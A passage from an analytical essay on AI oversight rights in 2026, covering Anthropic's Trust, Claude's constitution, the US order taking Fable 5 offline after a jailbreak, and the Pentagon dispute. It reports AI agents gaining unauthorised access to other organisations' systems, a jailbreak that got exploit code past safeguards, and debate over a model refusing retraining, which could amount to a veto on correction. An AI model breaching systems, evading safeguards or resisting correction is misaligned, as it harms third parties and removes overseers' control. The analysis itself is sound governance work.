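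The terms may also change. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock-market listing at a reasonable valuation, it would not be surprising if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general would have to consent, which makes these terms harder to abandon than a company policy.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

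Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gives outsiders part of the control over its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special Class T stock that lets it elect and remove some directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust's share of the board was to grow from one seat in five to three. Trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company, and Anthropic describes them as advisers to its board and leadership.

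The Trust cannot give orders about a model. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told the news site TheWrap that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) finds no direct power of dismissal in the company's 2026 prospectus either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

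If the trustees concluded that a running model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them with others who agreed. Those directors would have to win a board vote, and the board would have to instruct the managers, who would instruct the engineers. This process might work for a release planned months ahead, but not in an emergency.

Shortly before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, required the company to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to prevent the action. This account comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

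Even the Trust's majority on the board was weaker than it looked. Ewan Kingston, a business ethicist, quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. According to loops, the Trust filled four of the seven seats, but one of its directors resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three Trust directors, two directors elected by the common shareholders (Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president) and one elected by investors. The chief executive had the casting vote in a three-to-three split unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the Trust's directors could not outvote the rest of the board, although the Trust could have changed this by filling the seat.

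It has never been easy to tell who can override the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything they disliked. Fortune likewise reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end it. The certificate of incorporation contained no such provision, so loops infers that the mechanism is in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. Outsiders could therefore know that the Trust could be overridden, but not how many votes it took.

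The listing in November 2026 changed who holds the votes that the Trust does not. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, confirms that the Trust elects and removes a majority of the board. It also describes a single Class F share for the seven co-founders, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), Anthropic's first confidential draft did not include this share, and a later draft added it with no expiry date. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are cast in proportion to those of the other shareholders.

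| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Seats the Trust fills | Four of seven | A majority |
| Who decides the other seats | Common shareholders (two) and preferred shareholders (one) | Normally the co-founders, with 50.1% of the vote |
| Who can apparently override the Trust | A supermajority of investors | The co-founders and employees together |

The last entry in the table is based on *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which concludes that the founders, who include the chief executive and the president, can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive their own class of stock, which votes only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the listing protected the Trust from new investors but left it exposed to the people whose work it is supposed to oversee.

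The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rules to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominations and governance committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were directors appointed by the Trust. That committee is probably the closest thing Anthropic has to a board-level safety overseer. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but regards it as a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety.

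After Altman's dismissal, Time reports, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients who asked that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that it could. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to reverse the board's decision. Under the 2026 structure, Anthropic's founders and staff may be able to reverse one by voting in a future dispute. A vote would be more orderly, but it would not strengthen the trustees' position.

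### Rules trained into the model

Companies can also allocate oversight rights by training a model to accept orders from some people and refuse them from others. This training creates no legal right, but it may determine whose orders take effect. Researchers call the relevant disposition corrigibility, which here means that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown from the people entitled to order them.

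In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" that it uses to train its Claude models. It ranks those who may instruct Claude, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that build products on the model, then users. If they disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes make the final decision. The constitution says this is because current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and because a model that chose its own overseer would be dangerous. It does not base this authority on any special wisdom of the company's.

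The constitution also covers what Claude should do if someone bypasses those processes. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, a critical essay, quotes the rule that Claude need not obey someone merely because they have gained control of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its training. Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence of such a takeover, or if Anthropic commits extreme misconduct through its official processes. Even then, it should not deceive anyone, sabotage anything, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining.

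Someone who stole Claude's weights could therefore shut it down, but Claude should not do any work for them. This is sensible when wrongly shutting Claude down does less harm than wrongly using it, which is often but not always true. Retraining is a more difficult case, because Claude would also not resist a thief who tried to train it to be obedient.

The rule works only if someone can tell which processes are official. In a dispute like OpenAI's, the directors might order a halt while the chief executive they had just dismissed, backed by most of the staff, ordered the model to continue. The company's charter would determine who was entitled to decide. But the model would have only the information its operators gave it, so engineers who sided with the chief executive could present his order as the official one.

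Critics of the constitution disagree about whether Claude should be able to refuse Anthropic. The constitution lets Claude act as a conscientious objector and decline work it finds morally abhorrent. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* objects that a corrigible system should at least consent to retraining that would make it willing to do the work. Because a model's moral judgment may look sound in familiar situations and go badly wrong in new ones, the essay argues that Claude should try to persuade its overseers but comply if it fails. It also presents the opposing argument that a fully obedient model would carry out its owners' foolish or destructive plans.

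Refusing to help with a correction is very different from resisting being stopped. If Claude declines to write training data that would change its values, Anthropic's engineers can still write the data themselves, and Claude should not interfere. The company keeps its right to stop the model, and it keeps its right to correct the model as long as people can do so without the model's help. Correcting Claude without its help will get harder as it takes on more of the company's research, and a refusal could then come close to a veto over corrections.

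Microsoft's code of conduct for its own models is shorter and appears stricter. The company published a draft in September 2026 and invited public comments for six weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues report four constraints: a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. They approve of the shutdown rule but point out that it doesn't specify who controls the switch or who decides to use it. This matters for security as well as accountability, because anyone who could reach a model that accepted correction from everyone could easily stop it or steal it.

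Neither company can guarantee that training will produce the conduct it wants. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These cases show that a written rule about a model's behaviour needs testing as much as a written right in a charter does, though they do not show that Claude would resist a shutdown.

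### Whether a company may write these rules

Even if a trained rule worked perfectly, it would still be unclear why a private company should write it. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) calls Anthropic's document serious and unusually open, but denies that it has public authority. A team in San Francisco chose the values of Claude, which people in dozens of countries use. Abiri argues that a thorough text may even do harm by making questions that the public should debate look already answered.

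Abiri also objects that the constitution applies only to Anthropic's general-access models. The company has confirmed that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. When Anthropic and the Department of Defense disagreed about military uses in February 2026, the disputed limits came from a contract rather than the constitution. The constitution may therefore not apply where abuse of an AI system could be most serious.

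Abiri thinks Anthropic already knows that it could involve the public. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to ask about a thousand Americans for principles to govern a model. The public's list overlapped with the company's own by roughly 50%, and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution does not mention this experiment. The result is good evidence that public participation is feasible, but weaker evidence about legitimacy, because a panel convened by a company has no authority to bind anyone and a sample of Americans does not represent users elsewhere.

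Abiri argues that publishing a document does not make its writers accountable to the people it affects. Defending Anthropic on the grounds that someone has to decide, and that the company is at least deciding thoughtfully, therefore confuses transparency with legitimacy, in his view. His argument is convincing for Claude's values in general, because a company has no evident right to settle moral questions for everyone else.

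This argument is less convincing for the rules on correction and shutdown. Anthropic says it has the last word because current law and custom make it responsible. A legislature can change the law, and if Claude accepts correction, the public can later replace every other rule in the constitution. A model that resisted changes to its values would deny later voters that choice, even if an earlier public had chosen those values democratically. Until a public body takes over the decision, a company that trains its models to accept correction does more to preserve the public's ability to change the rules than one that does not.

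This reply supports an interim arrangement. Abiri sees the constitution in roughly the same way, calling it a placeholder for institutions that do not yet exist. The reply also assumes that Anthropic would obey a public authority that told it to stop or change a model. The constitution makes Claude answer to Anthropic, so a regulator who wanted Claude to stop would normally have to get the company to give the order.

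## How orders, requests and threats worked in 2026

American officials tried a threat, an order and a request to influence AI developers in 2026. In February the Pentagon threatened to cut Anthropic off from defence work unless it dropped two limits on military use. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreign users from its two newest models. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a release. With no AI statute to invoke, officials relied on older laws or on the companies' willingness to cooperate.

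### The order that took two models offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about Fable several times beforehand and heard no objection.

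Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the news reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

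The government asked before it ordered, but the two sides disagree about how it asked. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which the caller did not explain. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that it refused. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. On either account, the models were still running when the 90 minutes ran out.

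The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The government did not publish the letter, but the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
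- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it tell a company that particular exports need a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first of these powers before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). The department fairly often sends companies private letters imposing licence requirements, but usually to stop them selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

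Two news agencies saw the letter and described its reasoning differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick feared the models would reach foreign military intelligence. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*) that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both may be right, since Lutnick could have named the risk that the regulation mentions without offering evidence of it.

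Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The ban on foreign users therefore covered foreign nationals living in America, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order took effect at once, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

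Lutnick seems to have wanted the models taken offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned him that night after realising this would have to happen, Lutnick replied that it was the goal. He had used a law about foreigners to withdraw a product, and the law was poorly suited to that purpose. Read literally, the letter did not stop an American criminal from using Fable, but it barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the model they might have to repair.

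### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", but Anthropic described something much more ordinary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The flaws Anthropic had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known.

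Anthropic gave a fuller account at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

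Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. However, Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic, and the letter came only two days after the order. A US official said the government had run its own tests, but it published no results that anyone could compare with Anthropic's.

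On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this jailbreak. But showing that weaker models can do the same thing doesn't settle whether officials were right to worry. Anthropic considered Fable safe for the public because its safeguards blocked abilities that weaker models lack. Somebody got past those safeguards within three days, so it was reasonable to ask what else might get past them, and perhaps to pause the model while someone checked. A shutdown of nearly three weeks is much harder to justify on this evidence, as is confining it to one company when Jassy had warned Bessent about all of them.

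Mowshowitz takes a similar position in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He denies that there was any jailbreak but still concludes that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked. He reasons that the White House needs to be able to demand this if it has a good reason, and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to negotiate. They had to satisfy the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office. A US official told Axios that both found the company's first changes inadequate.

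On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back for users the government trusted while Fable, the public version, stayed off. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

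By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. It had also promised the government expanded early access to some future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Officials restored access in stages and made it depend on evidence, as Perez observes, but no rule required this. They published no standard that Anthropic had to meet, and the heads of several agencies approved the changes one after another.

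The first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech. The company, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded every statutory power that could support it (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The government lifted the controls a week later.

Legion's argument is serious. When a foreigner uses Fable, the model stays on American servers and the user receives only its answers. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

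Rozenshtein, a law professor, nevertheless found the order's legal framework plausible, because the regulations define "technology" broadly enough that they might cover dangerous information a model produces. But to ban all foreign use on that basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about that. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

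### The request that delayed GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

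OpenAI complied and, on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos, gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. The government had approved each company, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described this more mildly, saying that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government and was starting with a limited preview at the government's request.

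The officials cited no statute. Perez traces their leverage to OpenAI's 2024 testing agreement with the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Neither that agreement nor the June executive order gave the government a right to delay a release, so OpenAI could have declined without breaking any rule.

The evidence also differed from the evidence against Fable in that nobody reported a particular flaw. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it. OpenAI replied that the model was better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and that it fell short of the "critical" level in the company's own safety framework. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions.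 OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees to expect about that long a delay.

When a source said that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, a White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This position is convenient for a government because, if officials have decided nothing, they don't have to give reasons, and a company left off the list of 20 has no decision to appeal. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public complaint that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default.

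OpenAI may have complied partly because of what had just happened to its competitor. After the June order, one person familiar with the matter called it "a de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would not cross the White House. If so, nobody would have needed to threaten OpenAI. But the company had started working with officials on the release before the order and hoped to help shape the process for future models, so it might well have agreed to some delay anyway.

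### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the third dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. Pentagon officials answered that commanders could not depend on software that might refuse a lawful task. The underlying disagreement was over whether the maker or the user of a model may limit what it does.

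The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The company let the deadline pass. Hegseth then announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology.

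The formal notice followed on 4 March and covered less. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in Pentagon procurement, a label the government had never before given to an American business. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, even though it had labelled the company a risk.

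Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In late March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily stopped the government from enforcing the wider ban, as MeriTalk reports. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation under the first statute was unlawful. That statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns adversaries who may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking to work with Anthropic after designating it, which was inconsistent with suspecting it of sabotage. She also held that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

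The victory did Anthropic little good at the Pentagon, because the designation under the second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, stayed in force. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. This statute covers anyone who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might block military ones.

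Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer similarly warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that, by the majority's reasoning, a cloud company that threatened to cut off the government for not paying its bills might also be a supply chain risk.

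The ruling could also weaken oversight. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, but the majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A developer needs much the same abilities to correct a model that goes wrong. If those abilities make it a security risk, a developer that wants military work has a reason to give them up.

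A presidential memorandum on national security, issued in early June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that national security staff depend on for their missions. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes the irony that, a week later, the same government made Anthropic cut off allied governments in this way.

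Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, though the ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using it.

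### When official pressure becomes unlawful coercion

American officials may try to persuade a company to do almost anything, but the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits their use of threats. The Supreme Court has drawn the line between persuasion and threats mainly in cases about books, insurance and social media.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone. It sent a distributor lists of books that it considered objectionable for young people and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what he had done about the lists. The distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship, even though he had been legally free to ignore the lists.

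New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. The test is whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action intended to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. But an appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

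When officials put pressure on a company, anyone other than the company can find it hard to sue, as *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows. Two states and five social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The platforms had their own policies and reasons for removing posts, and the Court found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials were likely to harm them in future. It ruled against them without deciding whether the pressure had been lawful.

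These rulings protect speech and do not forbid coercion in general. If an official threatens a developer solely to make it pause a dangerous model, the developer can rely on these rulings only if releasing or running the model counts as speech, which is unsettled. Courts have treated published computer code as protected, as Herrera and Nolan mention, but Anthropic never published Fable's code and offered the model only through its own and its partners' services. A developer may do better to argue, as Legion did about the June order, that the official had no statutory power to act.

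The request to OpenAI would be the hardest of the three to challenge. OpenAI could point out that the request came within two weeks of the order against Anthropic, and that Lutnick, who had signed that order, personally discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman. But no official is known to have threatened OpenAI, and the company presented its cooperation as voluntary. A customer who had to wait for the model would face much the same difficulty as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, since OpenAI might have staggered the release anyway.

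Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about speech, because the company had publicly criticised the government's plans. To prove retaliation, it had to show that its speech was protected, that it suffered a serious penalty, and that the speech caused the penalty. The D.C. Circuit accepted the first two points but found that the designation resulted from the failed contract negotiations. Judge Lin considered much the same events and found that the government was punishing the company for its criticism. Until a higher court resolves this disagreement, a developer that refuses the government's terms and publicly explains why cannot be sure that the Constitution protects it.

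### How the three compare

| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Exclusion of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acted** | Commerce Secretary, at the president's direction | Two White House offices | Defense Secretary |
| **Authority** | Export-control law | None; voluntary agreements | Two procurement statutes |
| **Evidence** | One disputed jailbreak | General hacking ability | Claude's refusals and Anthropic's limits |
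| **Speed** | Offline within five hours | Limited from launch | Formal notice five days after the deadline |
| **Review** | A customer's lawsuit | None | Two courts, with opposite results |
| **Outcome** | Public access restored after 19 days, with a new classifier | General release after 13 days | Anthropic kept its limits and lost Pentagon work |

The June order worked quickly, although many lawyers doubted that it was valid. Anthropic publicly disagreed with it but obeyed the same night because the letter threatened criminal penalties and a court was unlikely to rule within hours. Plausible legal authority may therefore be enough to stop a model in an emergency. This is useful when the official is right, but it gives developers little protection against a mistaken order.

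Officials also had a formal power against Anthropic in February, but it did not get them what they wanted. Under procurement law, the Pentagon could stop using Claude but could not rewrite its limits. The outcome in June was probably different because Anthropic would have risked prosecution by refusing, whereas in February it stood to lose a customer and possibly other contracts, and chose to accept that loss.

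Companies did not always comply with requests. OpenAI agreed to one, and the result was milder than the June order, since some companies could use GPT-5.6 throughout and nobody lost a model they already relied on. But Anthropic did not withdraw Fable when officials first asked. A few weeks earlier, it had cut off a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos after the government raised concerns about links to China. The White House says it had threatened export controls in that case, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company acted without any such threat. So even when a company complied, it is hard to tell whether the request alone was enough or whether the company was considering what the government might do if it refused.

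The June order also does not fit neatly on either side of the debate about formal and informal oversight. It was formal in that a named official used a binding rule backed by penalties. But Congress had written that rule to control exports. It did not specify what evidence of danger would justify withdrawing an AI model or what would justify restoring it, so the officials and Anthropic settled those questions by bargaining. Supporters of legal rules can blame the confusion on the lack of a proper statute, and opponents can answer that officials stretch whatever powers they have. The episode is weak evidence about how a power designed for AI would work.

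It is hard to tell from three cases how much the results depended on the method officials used and how much on the circumstances. The same administration acted in all three, and two involved Anthropic, which many of its officials already distrusted. Some complained to Axios about the company's manner as much as its safeguards. The cases were also not independent, since OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic before it received its own request. And all three became public, whereas a quiet request that a developer obeyed or ignored might never become known.

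It is also impossible to say whether the officials prevented any harm, because nobody can know what would have happened if Fable had stayed online. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no jailbreak of the model that had led to a harmful result. Stopping was also technically easy. Anthropic could switch off its models and OpenAI could limit access to its own, so the three disputes provide no evidence about cases where a developer wants to obey but cannot make its system stop.

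## The case for fixing oversight rights in law

The four main arguments for fixing oversight rights in law concern competition between developers, arbitrary power, unequal access to decision-makers, and the chance that ordinary people will soon have little left to bargain with. They rest on different premises, so a reader can reject one and accept the others.

### Competition between developers

Anthropic's chief executive put the first argument to the industry on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies keep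 training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step on its own, but Amodei wanted government help with the other two. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as writing that regulating all US frontier companies would work best because it would also cover unwilling companies.

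His argument has three premises. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Slowing down alone also barely makes the world safer, because the rivals carry on. And no company will accept falling behind for long unless something makes the others slow down too. If all three are true, a company can sustain a long pause only under a rule that binds every competitor.

A table with invented numbers shows how this works. The first number in each pair is the outcome's value to company A, and the second is its value to company B.

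| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If companies A and B both slow down, they share a safe market and each get a payoff of 3. If both continue, they share a more dangerous market and get 2 each. If only one slows down, the other takes most of its customers and gets 4, leaving it with 0. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 2, although they could have had 3.

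Suppose a law now imposes a fine of 3 on any company that continues. If the regulator always catches offenders, continuing is worth 1 when the rival slows down and −1 when the rival continues, so both companies slow down. But if the regulator catches only half of offenders, the expected fine drops to 1.5. Continuing is then worth 2.5 when the rival slows down, which is less than the 3 from slowing down too, and 0.5 when the rival continues, which is more than the 0 from slowing down alone. With such weak enforcement, each company will slow down only if it trusts the other to do the same. This helps to explain why Amodei starts with evaluators who can verify what a company is doing.

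The table may overstate developers' greed. One market-leading company has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so, according to Lawfare. If so, taking the lead over a paused rival is worth less than 3 to it, and it needs proof that the others have stopped but no threat of a fine. The law would still matter because American courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns. If a court found that restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, a safety motive would probably not make it lawful. Congress might therefore have to permit joint pauses, even if developers would pause without being ordered to.

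Several rivals accepted Amodei's diagnosis. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too, but saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed and, according to Sharma (2026) in *From AI race to AI brakes*, linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide body that would test frontier models before release. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that month that none of them had named a forthcoming model that would be delayed as a result.

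David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead without anyone's permission. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies have a duopoly and set the pace themselves. A duopoly does not answer the argument, since the table contains only two companies and both continue. There are also more than two companies, as Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

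Sacks makes a stronger point when he says that companies already have selfish reasons to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits. Some have slowed down without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks. Mark Zuckerberg says Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same (The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*). In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

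All of these delays are short. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). No company has volunteered for the extra year or two that he thinks would make a great difference. The first premise is convincing for long stops, but companies can evidently manage short ones. The premise also has little bearing on inspection because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, a laboratory can publish who can stop its systems without revealing anything about its models or slowing down.

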